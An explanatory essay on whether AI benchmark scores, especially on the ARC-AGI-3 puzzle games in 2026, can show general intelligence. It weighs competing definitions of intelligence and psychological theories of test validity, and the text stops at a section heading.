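# Whether AI benchmark scores measure general intelligence

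## What a benchmark score is and what people infer from it

An AI benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which researchers use to compare AI systems. The score is usually a percentage, and companies publish tables of these scores when they release a new model. Many people take a high score to mean that the system can reason, or even that it has general intelligence, the capacity people have to deal with many different kinds of problems. A machine with that capacity would be an artificial general intelligence (AGI), although the term has several competing definitions.

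Benchmark results have influenced AI research for decades. Quanta Magazine's *He Wants AI Benchmarking To Be a Science, Not a Dark Art* (2026) recounts that the US defence research agency DARPA introduced a speech-to-text benchmark in 1987, and that the best AI systems could not beat simple statistical methods on it. Their poor results contributed to a long slump in interest and funding. In 2012 a neural network beat its rivals by a wide margin on ImageNet, an image-classification benchmark, and the boom in deep learning followed.

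Nobody considered ImageNet a test of general intelligence. ARC-AGI-3, a set of small puzzle games released in March 2026, is more closely related to the idea because its makers designed it to show how far AI still is from AGI. The best systems scored under 1% on it that spring and close to 100% in the autumn. In September, two prominent technology executives said that AGI had arrived.

### The parts of a benchmark

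Each task or question in a benchmark is called an item. In ARC-AGI-2, an earlier and simpler benchmark from the makers of ARC-AGI-3, an item is a visual puzzle. The test-taker sees a few pairs of coloured grids, each showing a pattern before and after a transformation, and has to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. *ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026) reports that people take about 300 seconds per puzzle on average.

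An AI model receives the same puzzle as text. Software converts the grids into arrays of numbers and sends them to the model in a prompt. The model replies with an array of its own, which the software extracts and compares with the correct one. The model gets credit only if the two match. If it never produces an answer, the item counts as wrong, according to the notes to ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard*. In the simplest case, the aggregate score is the number of correct items divided by the total number of items. This score leaves out most of the detail. Two systems that both score 60% may have solved quite different sets of puzzles, and a near miss counts the same as a blank.

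The harness is the software around the model. It controls what the model sees, what it can remember between steps and which tools it can use. A published score therefore describes a model running in a particular harness with particular settings. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) says that evaluations "rarely measure models in isolation".

A percentage is hard to interpret without a comparison, because 60% could be poor or remarkable depending on how hard the items are. Benchmark makers usually supply a human baseline, which is the human result they compare with the system's. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) reports that between two and ten members of the public attempted each ARC-AGI-2 puzzle, and that each puzzle included in the benchmark was solved by at least two of the people who tried it. This means that people can solve the whole benchmark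 as a group, but not that a typical person would get every puzzle right.

### ARC-AGI-3 as a test-taker meets it

ARC-AGI-3 replaces the static puzzle with a game. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 cells, each in one of 16 colours, and gets no instructions, rules or stated goal. Depending on the game, the player can use up to five keys, undo a move or click on a cell. After each action, the game shows a new grid or a short animated sequence of grids. Nothing then changes until the player acts again, so quick reflexes don't help. The player has to experiment to find out what each key does and what counts as winning.

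Every game has at least six levels. The first is a tutorial, easy enough that random key presses sometimes solve it. Later levels add new mechanics and combine them with earlier ones. The game tu93, for example, is a kind of maze with guards and moving patrols. The designers left out letters, digits and familiar pictures such as flowers or keys. They identify the games in public only by four-character codes, because a descriptive name might give away the goal. A player should need only the understanding that people have without schooling: that objects persist and collide, that some shapes lie inside others, and that some things move with a purpose.

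An AI system receives the grid as text, along with a short prompt. The prompt begins "You are playing a game. Your goal is to win." and then explains how to submit a move. It contains nothing about the game itself.

Scoring a game takes more steps than scoring a static puzzle. The harness takes the last action in the model's reply, sends it to the game, and returns the new grid to the model. This repeats until the model completes the level or has used five times as many actions as the human baseline. A completed level earns credit, which decreases the further the model's action count exceeds the human baseline. The level scores are combined into a score for the game. The published percentage is the average across 55 games that ARC Prize keeps private, so a single game can shift it by at most 1.8 points.

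The human baseline comes from 486 people who played candidate games in 90-minute sessions at a test centre in San Francisco. Ten people tried each game, and ARC Prize considered it for the benchmark only if at least two of them finished every level the first time they played. *Announcing ARC-AGI-3* (2026) summarised this as "Humans score 100%." But OpenAI estimated from the official logs of human play that the average tester scored 48% on the public games under the benchmark's own scoring.

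### From under 1% to 100% in eight months

In the same announcement, on 25 March 2026, ARC Prize reported that frontier AI, meaning the most capable models at the time, scored 0.26%. The foundation's April paper lists four leading models with scores between 0.10% and 0.50%. The later figures below come from ARC Prize's *Results*, except the two for GPT-6 Astra, which come from its *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*.

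| Date (2026) | Model | Score on ARC-AGI-3 |
|---|---|---|
| March | Claude Opus 4.6 (Anthropic) | 0.50% |
| 9 July | GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | 7.78% |
| 24 July | Claude Opus 5 (Anthropic) | 30.16% |
| September | GPT-6 Astra (OpenAI) | 62.7% or 99.9%, depending on the harness |
| 9 November | Claude Fable 5.2 (Anthropic) | 97.72% |
| 10 November | Gemini 4 Carbon (Google) | 99.09% |
| 17 November | GPT-6.2 (OpenAI) | 100.00% |

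ARC Prize tested Astra in two setups. The Standard harness gives every model the same minimal interface, and the Provider Adapter also preserves the model's hidden reasoning from one turn to the next. Astra scored 62.7% with the Standard harness and 99.9% with the Provider Adapter. A comparison that spread in September set the 99.9% beside GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, which came from the Standard harness. The Next Web's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* corrects this comparison and acknowledges that the site had published it. The fair comparison is 62.7% with 7.8%, which is still an eightfold rise in two months. According to Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*, GPT-6.2's perfect score also came with the Provider Adapter.

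Even with the harness fixed, one model can get several scores. ARC Prize tested Astra at six settings that control how much the model reasons before it acts. Its scores ranged from 96.7% to 99.9% in the Provider Adapter and from 17.5% to 62.7% in the Standard harness. The headline figure for each harness is the highest of the six scores.

The rise was also limited to the strongest models. Meta's Muse Spark Open, which ARC Prize lists under 15 October, scored 0.42%, about the same as the leading models scored in March. The benchmark was close to saturation, the point where the best systems score too high for it to distinguish between them, but it still separated those systems sharply from the rest.

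### The steps from a score to general intelligence

To get from a number like 99.9% to a statement about AGI, one has to make a chain of claims:

1. This system solved these items.
2. It would solve others like them.
3. So it has the ability that the items call for.
4. So it is generally intelligent.

Testers observe only that the system solved these items. Even that claim assumes that the scoring rule is accurate and that the reader and the tester mean the same thing by "this system". Someone who hears that Astra scored 99.9% will probably think of the model alone, but the score is for the model and the adapter together.

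The inference that a system would solve similar items assumes that the test items are a fair sample of a larger collection and that the system had no special preparation for them. To limit such preparation, ARC Prize keeps 110 of its 135 games private and excludes scores on the 25 public games from its official leaderboard. The private games are also harder than the public ones and have different mechanics. It is still unclear how similar other tasks must be for the inference to hold. A score may be a better guide to new games with the same designers, grid and controls than to tasks that differ more. Muse Spark Open scored 89.0% on ARC-AGI-1, the first benchmark in the series, but 0.42% on ARC-AGI-3, although both use coloured grids with unstated rules. Someone who had seen only the first score might well have expected a higher score on ARC-AGI-3.

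The claim about ability concerns what testers call a construct, an ability that a test is meant to measure but that no one can see directly, such as reasoning. ARC Prize names four for its games: exploration, modelling (working out how the game behaves), goal-setting, and planning with execution. Reading a score as a measure of these abilities assumes that a system could hardly succeed without them. The designers could rule out success by luck. They had programs press keys at random for up to a million steps to check that this solved no level after the tutorial, and they rejected levels that random play would solve more often than once in 10,000 tries. Other ways to win without these abilities are harder to rule out, because nobody can list them all in advance.

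The last claim, that the system is generally intelligent, requires a different kind of assumption, which is that the ability either is general intelligence or never occurs without it. Testing the system on more games can't establish this, because the assumption concerns everything outside the games. ARC Prize describes its benchmark as tightly bounded in scope, with deterministic mechanics and closed-ended goals, and says that it does not represent the complexity of the real world. A system could master every such game and still be poor at tasks where the rules change or where nobody can say what counts as success.

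Low scores can also mislead. When GPT-5.6 Sol got 7.8% in July, it had already solved the cycle double cover conjecture, a longstanding open problem in mathematics, and beaten the video game Pokémon FireRed. OpenAI traced much of the poor result to the harness. The score correctly recorded which levels the system had completed and how efficiently, but it was a poor measure of what the model could do.

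### The claims of September 2026

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026. At the launch, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, told reporters that people might come to see the model as the arrival of AGI, and closed with "Welcome to the AGI era" (Axios, *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts*, 2026). He said he believed OpenAI had reached AGI, but he left it to users to decide whether Astra met the definition. In an interview recorded before the launch, he was vaguer about which model would qualify, saying that the previous model, Astra or the next one would cross most people's threshold for AGI (Stratechery, *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*).

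Three days after the launch, Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, wrote without hedging on X that "AGI has arrived". The Next Web's *Jensen Huang says AGI has arrived, and 400,000 more GPUs are coming* (2026) points out that Nvidia had sold OpenAI the chips that trained Astra and had invested $30 billion in the company in February. The AI critic Gary Marcus raised the same conflict of interest. The conflict is a reason to want better evidence than Huang's word, but it doesn't make his claim false.

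ARC Prize had the benchmark result that looked most like evidence of AGI. It called Astra's result meaningful progress towards generalisation but added, "we are not claiming that it is AGI". Mike Knoop, a co-founder, wrote that the evidence for AGI was lacking. ARC Prize builds tests for AGI, so it has its own reasons to think the work unfinished. But it had already said when it launched ARC-AGI-3 that saturating the benchmark would not prove AGI. It built the benchmark's games to expose a gap between AI and people. A system that fails them may well have such a gap, but passing them shows only that it has no gap these games can detect.

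Two Australian researchers objected to the inference in more general terms when the magazine Information Age asked them about it. Toby Walsh of the University of New South Wales said that ARC-AGI-3 measures a very specific part of AGI, and that the "general" in the name probably means there will never be a single test for it. Rebecca Johnson of the University of Sydney said that a high score can show that a system performs well on the benchmark, but cannot, on its own, show that the system has crossed into a different category of intelligence.

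The broadest check on the claims came from the AGI Society, which has a research conference and a journal on the subject. Its *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) compares Astra's results with many tests that researchers have proposed over the decades. They include Alan Turing's imitation game, in which a machine has to converse like a person, as well as a "coffee test", a "robot student test" and an "employment test". A more recent proposal, by Marcus and the former OpenAI researcher Miles Brundage, lists ten tasks, including writing a screenplay of Oscar calibre and mastering a new video game within hours. Success on eight of the ten would count as strong evidence of generality.

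The comparison was inconclusive. Astra scored high on some demanding benchmarks, such as 97.6% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of mathematics problems, but middling on others, such as 41.4% on AutomationBench. Nobody had tried Astra on many of the proposed tests, and the only evidence the society could cite for the imitation game came from earlier GPT models. The society also warned against crediting one system with the feats of another. Within days of the AGI claims, OpenAI published a proof on the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow, but the company said that a more capable internal model had produced it and that Astra had only helped to formalise and check it. Overall, the society found that "there is no generally accepted empirical test for AGI".

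By its account, neither Brockman nor Huang had named a definition or test that Astra was supposed to have met. Huang had given a definition in March, when he described AGI as the ability to create a billion-dollar company (Roytburg, 2026, *AGI is here, Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang has declared*), but his September post didn't mention it. By other people's definitions, the announcement came either years late or far too early. Musser, in *AI labs are claiming "AGI" is imminent*, quotes Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google, who holds that AGI arrived with the first large language models, and Joscha Bach, an early AGI researcher, who thinks a truly intelligent system would learn far more from far less text.

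## What "general intelligence" means when a test claims to measure it

Agüera y Arcas and Bach disagree partly because one looks at the range of things a language model can do, and the other looks at how much text it needed to learn them. Researchers use "general intelligence" in at least four senses, and each needs a different kind of test.

| Meaning | A system is generally intelligent to the extent that | Test it calls for |
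|---|---|---|
| Breadth | it performs well over a wide range of tasks | A large, varied sample of tasks |
| Learning efficiency | it gains skill at new tasks from little prior knowledge and little practice | Unfamiliar tasks, with a record of what the system already knew and how much it practised |
| Common factor | it stands high on the single dimension that explains why scores on different mental tests rise and fall together | Many tests, given to many systems |
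| Parity with people | it equals a specified group of people on every ability in a list | A separate test for each ability, given to people as well |

### Breadth

Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, condensed many expert definitions of intelligence into one, an agent's "ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments", and then expressed it as a formula.

An agent is anything that acts, and an environment is anything that responds. At each turn the environment sends the agent an observation and a reward, which is a number, and the agent replies with an action. In one of their examples, the environment tosses two coins and the agent guesses how many heads will come up. If the coins are fair, the best policy is always to guess one. If they are biased, an intelligent agent notices after a while and changes its guess. Almost any game or test fits this scheme. The universal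 intelligence of an agent π is then

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)

Here μ is an environment, and V(π, μ) is the total reward the agent can expect to collect in it, which by definition never exceeds 1. The sum runs over every such environment that a computer could simulate. K(μ) is the environment's Kolmogorov complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it. Each extra bit halves an environment's weight, so one that takes 10 bits to describe counts about a thousand times as much as one that takes 20.

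Some weighting is necessary, because nobody can give equal weight to infinitely many environments. Legg and Hutter give simpler environments more weight because of Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation of the data. With these weights, an agent that follows the principle does well on average.

The measure ranks some familiar machines sensibly. Deep Blue, the chess computer that beat Garry Kasparov in 1997, earns a high reward in one fairly complex environment and very little anywhere else. It therefore scores below a crude program that keeps a table of which actions have earned rewards. Quick learners score higher because they start collecting rewards sooner. The amount of computing an agent uses makes no difference to its score.

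Nobody can calculate Υ, however, because it involves an infinite sum and K cannot be computed. To know that a program is the shortest, one has to rule out every shorter one, and no general method can tell which of those would eventually finish and produce the same result. Legg and Hutter present the formula as an ideal and suggest estimating it by testing the agent in environments made from randomly generated programs. *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (Legg and Veness, 2011) develops this approach.

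The weights are also open to dispute. K depends on the programming language, and a different choice can reorder the agents, although Legg and Hutter expect the effect to be small for very capable ones. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports measuring decisions over many environments but rejects Occam's razor as the basis for the weights. People might not do well on the measure. Legg and Hutter concede that the human brain is quite specialised and that some learning algorithms might compare well with it. Still, *From AGI to ASI* (2026) defines progress in AI as a rise in a system's hypothetical Legg–Hutter score.

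Legg later helped to write a more practical scheme at Google DeepMind, called Levels of AGI. Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues (2023), in *Position*, sort systems into a grid with two columns, "narrow" and "general". The rows describe how well a system performs compared with people:

| Level | Performance |
|---|---|
| Emerging | equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled person |
| Competent | at least the 50th percentile of skilled adults |
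| Expert | at least the 90th percentile |
| Virtuoso | at least the 99th percentile |
| Superhuman | better than everyone |

"Levels of AGI" counts a system as Competent AGI if it reaches at least the 50th percentile of skilled adults on most cognitive tasks. "Skilled" means that a system's English writing, for instance, is compared only with that of people who are fluent and literate in English. The paper rated ChatGPT and its rivals as Emerging AGI in September 2023, because they wrote short essays and simple code competently but fell short of that level on most other tasks.

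Without an agreed list of cognitive tasks, nobody can say whether a system has mastered "most cognitive tasks", and Morris and colleagues acknowledge that an unambiguous rating would need a standardised benchmark. *Defining AI Agents*, a 2026 survey, reports that Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025), in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, objected to the columns because a system's generality should be a matter of degree, and that they proposed five levels of it.

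### Learning efficiency

When a person plays chess well, we can infer that they are intelligent, because nobody is born knowing chess and they must have learned it using abilities they could use on other tasks. The inference fails for the chess computer Deep Blue because its engineers built its chess ability into it. In *On the Measure of Intelligence*, Chollet (2019) argues more generally that developers can reach any level of skill at a known task by building in knowledge or supplying more practice.

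His extreme case is a program that stores an enormous number of video game situations, each with a good response, and looks up the nearest match. With enough entries it would play well but have almost no ability to handle anything new. A real case is OpenAI Five, which trained on the equivalent of 45,000 years of the game Dota 2 and beat top human players. It could play only a restricted version with 16 of the game's more than 100 characters, and within days of its public release ordinary players had found strategies that reliably beat it.

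Chollet therefore defines intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires skill. Leaving out the weights for how much we value each task, a task contributes

skill × generalisation difficulty ÷ (priors + experience)

and the system's intelligence is the average over a stated range of tasks. All the terms except skill are fractions of the information in the shortest adequate solution. Priors are the part that the system already contains at the start. Experience is the relevant new information that it receives during practice. Generalisation difficulty is the part that the system still has to come up with, given what it started with and the simplest strategy that works in practice. If the test merely repeats the practice, this is zero.

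Suppose systems A and B both score 80% on unseen levels of a new game, A after 50 rounds of practice and B after 1,000. Both have priors of 0.2, and the generalisation difficulty is 0.5. Rounds that teach a system nothing new don't count towards its experience, so let A's experience be 0.3 and B's 0.8.

- A: 0.8 × 0.5 ÷ (0.2 + 0.3) = 0.8
- B: 0.8 × 0.5 ÷ (0.2 + 0.8) = 0.4

A leaderboard would show a tie, but on Chollet's measure A is twice as intelligent at this game. If A's developers had secretly trained it on thousands of similar games, so that its priors were 0.7, the denominator of A's fraction would rise to 1.0. The generalisation difficulty would be at most 0.3, since A lacked only that much of the solution. A's result would drop to 0.24 or less, below B's, although its score and its 50 rounds would not change.

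Like Legg and Hutter's, these quantities cannot be calculated exactly, because they depend on shortest programs. No one knows how much of a given solution a large language model already contains, either. Chollet's practical advice is to compare only systems with similar priors and see which needs less practice to reach a set level of skill.

*ARC-AGI-3* applies part of this advice. It defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a person can, as efficiently as a person can. The benchmark's action count includes practice during the test but not earlier training or reasoning between moves, so the score measures learning efficiency only if the games are new to the system.

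Chollet also disagrees with Legg and Hutter about whether intelligence can have a universal scale. He points out that people can find a near-shortest route through a small set of points but do badly when asked for the longest one. He concludes that human intelligence covers a broad but limited range of problems, that a test has to state its range, and that human tasks are the only range we can yet assess meaningfully.

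Others doubt that learning is the whole of intelligence. Gignac and Szodorai (2024), in *Defining intelligence*, regard learning as one of many components. They define intelligence as the maximal capacity to achieve novel goals, and they fault Legg and Hutter for not requiring novelty. In *On a measure of intelligence* (2024), a dialogue about Chollet's proposal, one speaker doubts that the everyday notion of intelligence reduces to efficient learning but accepts that such learning is a sign of it. Chollet says other definitions may be valid for other purposes.

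### A common factor, or parity with people

Psychologists had a technical meaning for general intelligence long before anyone spoke of AGI. People who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others, and the general factor, or *g*, is the dimension that accounts for much of this correlation. Gignac and Szodorai extend the idea to machines and describe AGI as reflecting what the performances of artificial systems have in common. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) calls it surprising that the AI debate has largely ignored the psychologists' definition.

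A general factor describes how a group of test-takers differ, so one system's score on one benchmark can't reveal it. Finding such a factor also wouldn't show that the test-takers have unlimited ability. Chollet compares the factor to physical fitness. Results in running, swimming and throwing would probably correlate, but even the fittest athlete can't survive on Venus.

Matching human performance is closer to what many non-specialists mean by AGI. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks et al., 2025) compares a system with a well-educated adult across ten abilities. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori et al., 2026) uses a different list of ten and proposes a comparison with a representative sample of adults who have at least an upper secondary education. The choice of comparison group can determine the result. A system might be better at mathematics than most adults in that sample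 and still fall well below the median mathematician, who would be the relevant comparison in *Levels of AGI*.

### Can a finite set of tasks stand for general ability?

Whichever meaning one chooses, a test contains a limited number of tasks. In *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark*, Raji, Bender and colleagues (2021) argue that no limited set of tasks can measure general ability. Their title comes from a children's book in which the Muppet Grover visits a museum that claims to hold everything in the world. He finds oddly assorted rooms and, finally, a door marked "Everything Else" that leads outside.

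"AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark" focuses on ImageNet and GLUE, a set of language tasks that its makers presented as a test of general language understanding. The paper argues that a benchmark's tasks are finite, that researchers choose them arbitrarily, and that the data always come from a particular context. General ability has no such limits, so a benchmark score cannot represent it, no matter how many tasks are added. The paper sets AGI aside, but its reasoning applies to AGI at least as well.

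The fact that every benchmark is finite proves little by itself, because what matters is how a sample relates to the whole. A poll of 1,000 voters can describe a country of millions to within about three percentage points if the pollster draws the voters at random from the whole electorate.

The charge of arbitrary choice fits GLUE and ImageNet well. GLUE's makers asked colleagues for ideas, received about 30, and cut them to eight or nine, mainly on practical grounds such as licences and file formats. ImageNet's categories came from WordNet, a dictionary-like database built for another purpose. But later designers can correct this fault. Raji and colleagues themselves say that designers of a real test of general abilities would choose its tasks systematically or from a theory of those abilities. Burnell and colleagues try to do this using research on human cognition, although they find large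 gaps in the available tests, including those for learning and attention.

Context is harder to remove from a test. About 45% of ImageNet's pictures came from the United States and only about 1% each from China and India, and GLUE is entirely in English. Abstract puzzles such as those in ARC-AGI-3 avoid the most obvious cultural content, but they are unlike most of what people do.

The argument depends most on the claim that general ability is open-ended. No one has a list of all the tasks that people can do or might need to do. Without such a list, a tester can't draw a random sample of tasks, so the comparison with polling fails.

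One reply is to define the space of tasks and then sample from it. Legg and Hutter's space is enormous but exactly defined, so random draws from it would support an estimate with a known margin of error. But the estimate would hold only for that space and its weighting of tasks, and random short programs have little to do with most human work. A tester could instead sample from the tasks that office workers did last year, which would be more relevant but would go out of date. Scores on ARC-AGI-3 have no such margin of error for games in general, because its designers invented and selected the games.

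Another reply is to design novel tasks instead of trying to cover everything. If nobody could have prepared for a task, a system that solves it must be able to handle something unforeseen, and that ability should also be useful for tasks the test leaves out. *ARC Prize 2025* says the defining characteristic of the ARC-AGI puzzles is that nobody can prepare for them in advance. For ARC-AGI-3, the designers considered two games probably too similar if one program could solve both and was at least 50% shorter than two separate solutions combined.

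This check compares the games with each other, but novelty also depends on what the test-taker has seen. *ARC-AGI-3* describes how developers can remove that novelty by having a model invent similar tasks, solve them, check the solutions and train on the successful reasoning, possibly millions of times. ARC Prize believes something like this happened with its first two benchmarks, whether or not anyone intended it.

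Using new tasks therefore answers only part of the objection, because experiments are still needed to show how far success on new games extends to other tasks. Chollet accepts this and says that an ideal benchmark would show how well its scores predict success on real-world tasks. Raji and colleagues would instead restrict benchmarks to concrete, well-defined tasks and study broader abilities by other means, such as analysing errors.

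### Generality without "intelligence"

In *On the Measure of a Model*, Dhar, Oldenburg and Søgaard (2025) propose dropping the term "intelligence" and measuring only generality, which they define as a model's expected performance over a distribution of tasks. This definition doesn't assume that a fixed set of tasks will always be representative, or that a hidden property called intelligence explains success.

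They illustrate this with three engineers who build robots for handball, badminton and polo. One trains robots for all three sports and succeeds. Another trains them only for handball and badminton, and they fail at polo. The last looks for an underlying "athletic intelligence" and finds that nothing of the kind can satisfy the conflicting demands of the three games. The story shows that one can aim for breadth without believing in a hidden ability, but it doesn't rule out such an ability, because the last engineer's failure is stipulated. In his fitness example, Chollet guesses the opposite, that different sports do draw on a shared ability.

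There is evidence that models rank differently on the ARC-AGI puzzles and on LMArena, where people vote for the answers they prefer. This is a good reason not to use a puzzle score to choose a chatbot. It is weaker evidence against the concept of intelligence, since people may prefer an answer for its style.

Dhar and colleagues recognise that averages can hide important differences. Two models may have the same average even though one fails on the easiest tasks and the other on the hardest. They therefore add a second measure, also called generality, which is higher when a model's successes are concentrated within a narrow band of difficulty. By their formula, a model that solves everything up to difficulty 1 and nothing harder gets about 3.5, while one that solves everything up to difficulty 10 gets about 0.11. The second model can do everything the first can and much more, so the measure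 makes sense only alongside a measure of capability.

Dropping the word "intelligence" makes claims easier to check, but someone still has to choose the distribution of tasks, which is the problem Raji and colleagues raised.

### A mathematician that is slow at board games

A system could prove theorems that mathematicians have failed to prove for decades, yet need more practice than a child to learn a new board game. GPT-5.6 Sol looked rather like this in July 2026, although much of its poor ARC-AGI-3 score was due to the harness.

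If general intelligence means breadth, the answer depends on what else the system can do. In Levels of AGI, it would rank very high in the narrow column for mathematics. It could also be a Competent AGI if it matched the median skilled adult on most cognitive tasks, even if it played one board game badly. Slowness at learning anything new would be more serious, because Morris and colleagues include learning new skills in their description of a general system. Slow learning would also lower the system's score on Legg and Hutter's measure, because it would lose rewards in a great many simple environments, while theorem-proving is complex and so has little weight.

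If the tests measure learning efficiency, the system's performance on the board game counts heavily against it. The theorems are harder to judge because the system may have trained on much of the mathematical literature, which would give it a lot of prior knowledge. But the literature didn't contain the proofs, so the system had to go beyond what it had learned. It could learn efficiently in mathematics but not in games, so its overall result would depend on which tasks the tester included. It is not an AGI by ARC-AGI-3's definition, because people can acquire at least one skill more efficiently.

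If general intelligence is a common factor, these two results can't show how much of it the system has. To find out, a tester would have to give many tests to many systems. If skill at proofs and speed at learning games usually went together, this system would be an exception, but it might still score high on the factor because of its other results. If the scores showed no common factor, general intelligence in this sense wouldn't exist, and the system couldn't be rated on it.

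The answer is clearest if general intelligence means matching people. Burnell and colleagues list learning as a separate faculty and consider a system below the human median on any faculty to have a significant weakness. If the system were as slow on the other learning tests as it is at the board game, it would fail to match people, however many theorems it proved.

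## What makes a test a valid measure

Once testers have chosen a meaning for "general intelligence", they still have to show that their test measures it. Psychologists call this the problem of validity. *Measurement to Meaning* (Salaudeen, Reuel et al., 2025) illustrates it with a system that does well on problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students. From the same score, one person concludes that the system could also answer the linear algebra questions in a textbook, and another that it has the mathematical reasoning of a human expert. The first conclusion is much safer because the textbook questions are fairly similar to the olympiad problems. The second is harder to support because human reasoning also includes common sense and the ability to adapt, and olympiad problems provide little evidence of either.

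Calling a test valid means little without saying what to conclude from its scores. The *Standards for Educational and Psychological Testing* define validity as "the degree to which evidence and theory support the interpretations of test scores" for a proposed use. On this definition, a benchmark that fails as a measure of reasoning may still be a valid measure of something narrower, such as performance in mathematics competitions.

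### Reliability and the kinds of evidence

A test is reliable if the same system gets about the same score when someone repeats it and changes only things that shouldn't matter. Reliability is a concern with language models because they usually choose their words partly at random and may answer an item correctly on one run and wrongly on the next. A score that varies widely can't be a good measure of anything stable. A consistent score may still measure the wrong thing, just as bathroom scales give consistent readings that don't measure height.

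Rankings can be more reliable than the scores behind them. When researchers rebuilt the test set of ImageNet, the models' accuracy changed but their order did not, as Sühr, Salaudeen and colleagues (2025) recount in *Stop Evaluating AI with Human Tests, Develop Principled, AI-specific Tests instead*. But rankings can also change with the testing procedure. In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks and compared some of the resulting rankings with those in HELM, an older collection of results. On ten benchmarks the rank correlation averaged 0.74, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. On four others it averaged 0.25, probably because HELM had shown the models worked examples, which affected the format of their answers. These figures are rough because only three models appeared in both collections, so swapping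 two neighbours in a ranking is enough to lower the correlation from 1 to 0.5.

Validity also requires content evidence, which shows that the items are a fair sample of what the tester wants to measure. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of AIME, a mathematics exam that bans calculators and so uses numbers that keep the arithmetic easy. A benchmark made of AIME questions is therefore a poor sample of mathematics with large numbers, which language models did poorly on at the time.

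Criterion evidence compares scores with an outcome that matters in its own right. When the outcome comes later, the evidence is called predictive. In *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests*, the psychologists Cronbach and Meehl (1955) note that an employer doesn't care whether a worker can manipulate blocks, but a block test may predict something the employer does care about. In *Establishing Construct Validity in LLM Capability Benchmarks Requires Nomological Networks*, Freiesleben (2026) imagines someone who picks a language model to fill in tax forms because of its reasoning score. To justify the choice, they would have to try several models on real forms and find that the ones with higher scores made fewer mistakes, but they wouldn't need a theory of reasoning.

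General reasoning has no universally accepted outcome to check test scores against, so testers look at how the scores relate to those on other tests. They look for agreement with tests of the same construct (convergent evidence) and weaker agreement with tests of different constructs (discriminant evidence).

After dropping eight benchmarks that were saturated or sensitive to format, Desai and colleagues checked whether benchmarks for the same property agreed and whether benchmarks for different properties could be told apart. Benchmarks for the same capability, such as reasoning, mostly ranked the models in a similar order. Benchmarks for the same safety property, such as bias, often did not, perhaps because "bias" covers several things. Different capabilities were hard to tell apart. Reasoning benchmarks agreed with knowledge benchmarks about as well as with each other, which may partly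 reflect a general factor. Tests of two kinds of refusal were easier to tell apart. Models that refused harmful requests more often also tended to refuse harmless ones more often, and a single ability estimate poorly predicted their answers to both kinds of test.

BBQ, a benchmark for social bias, seems to measure something other than bias. In one item, Maria and John often go to the gym together, and the model has to say who is strong. The text doesn't give enough information to tell, so the right answer is that it can't be determined. A model might choose John because it is prejudiced or because it reasons carelessly. Models' rankings on BBQ accuracy were more similar to their rankings on the reasoning benchmarks than to those on the other bias benchmarks. Companies often publish BBQ accuracy as the only bias result for a new model.

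Two benchmarks can also agree because they have the same format. Desai and colleagues sorted benchmarks into multiple choice, free answers that software matches to a key, and free answers that another model grades. A shared format predicted agreement about twice as strongly as a shared concept did. Convergent evidence is therefore more convincing when the tests use different methods.

### Two accounts of validity

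What these correlations prove depends on what a construct is. For Cronbach and Meehl, a construct gets its meaning from the system of laws in which it occurs, which they call a nomological network. Some of these laws connect constructs with one another, and others connect them with things people can observe. Cronbach and Meehl hold that a construct must be linked to observation, at least indirectly, to be scientific.

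"Construct Validity in Psychological Tests" gives the example of a proposed test of proneness to anxiety. Scores on the test correlate 0.50 with how much students' palms sweat when they are told they have failed a psychology exam. On its own, this result could mean that the test measures academic ambition. But the scores also correlate 0.45 with fraternity brothers' ratings of how tense the students are, and 0.68 with an existing anxiety scale. They have almost no correlation with social class or career aims. Anxiety explains this pattern better than ambition does, which supports the claim that the test measures proneness to anxiety but doesn't prove it.

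A network of laws can eventually correct the evidence that people started with. People first judged temperature by touch, and early thermometers seemed sensible because their readings roughly agreed with touch. As the readings fitted into more physical laws, people came to trust them over their own hands. But people who attach different laws to the same word cannot validate a test together, and much of the argument about AGI has this problem. For example, if one researcher counts only open assault as aggressiveness and another includes suppressed hostility, the same results may convince one and not the other.

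Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden (2004), in *The Concept of Validity*, offer a simpler account. A test is valid for measuring an attribute if the attribute exists and differences in it cause differences in the results. On this account, validity is a property of the test and doesn't depend on what anyone knows about it. Correlations can be evidence of validity, but they don't establish it. Shoe size, for example, correlates with children's reading ability because both increase with age, but it doesn't measure reading ability. Borsboom and colleagues want researchers to study how the attribute produces the score rather than how it relates to other attributes.

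Both conditions can be hard to establish. Sühr and colleagues describe how psychologists began to argue in 1974 that people have a working memory as well as a short-term memory. It took decades of experiments to show that the two were connected but distinct.

The accounts set different requirements for AI benchmarks. Suppose a new benchmark for machine intelligence ranks models in the same order as older ones. This fits a network in which all of them measure intelligence, but Sühr and colleagues point out that if the older benchmarks were never valid, agreeing with them counts against the new one. The scores on all of them might reflect how much computing went into training each model. More computing could make models more intelligent or just help them memorise more, and someone who accepts the causal account would want to know which produced the scores.

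### A network for machine reasoning

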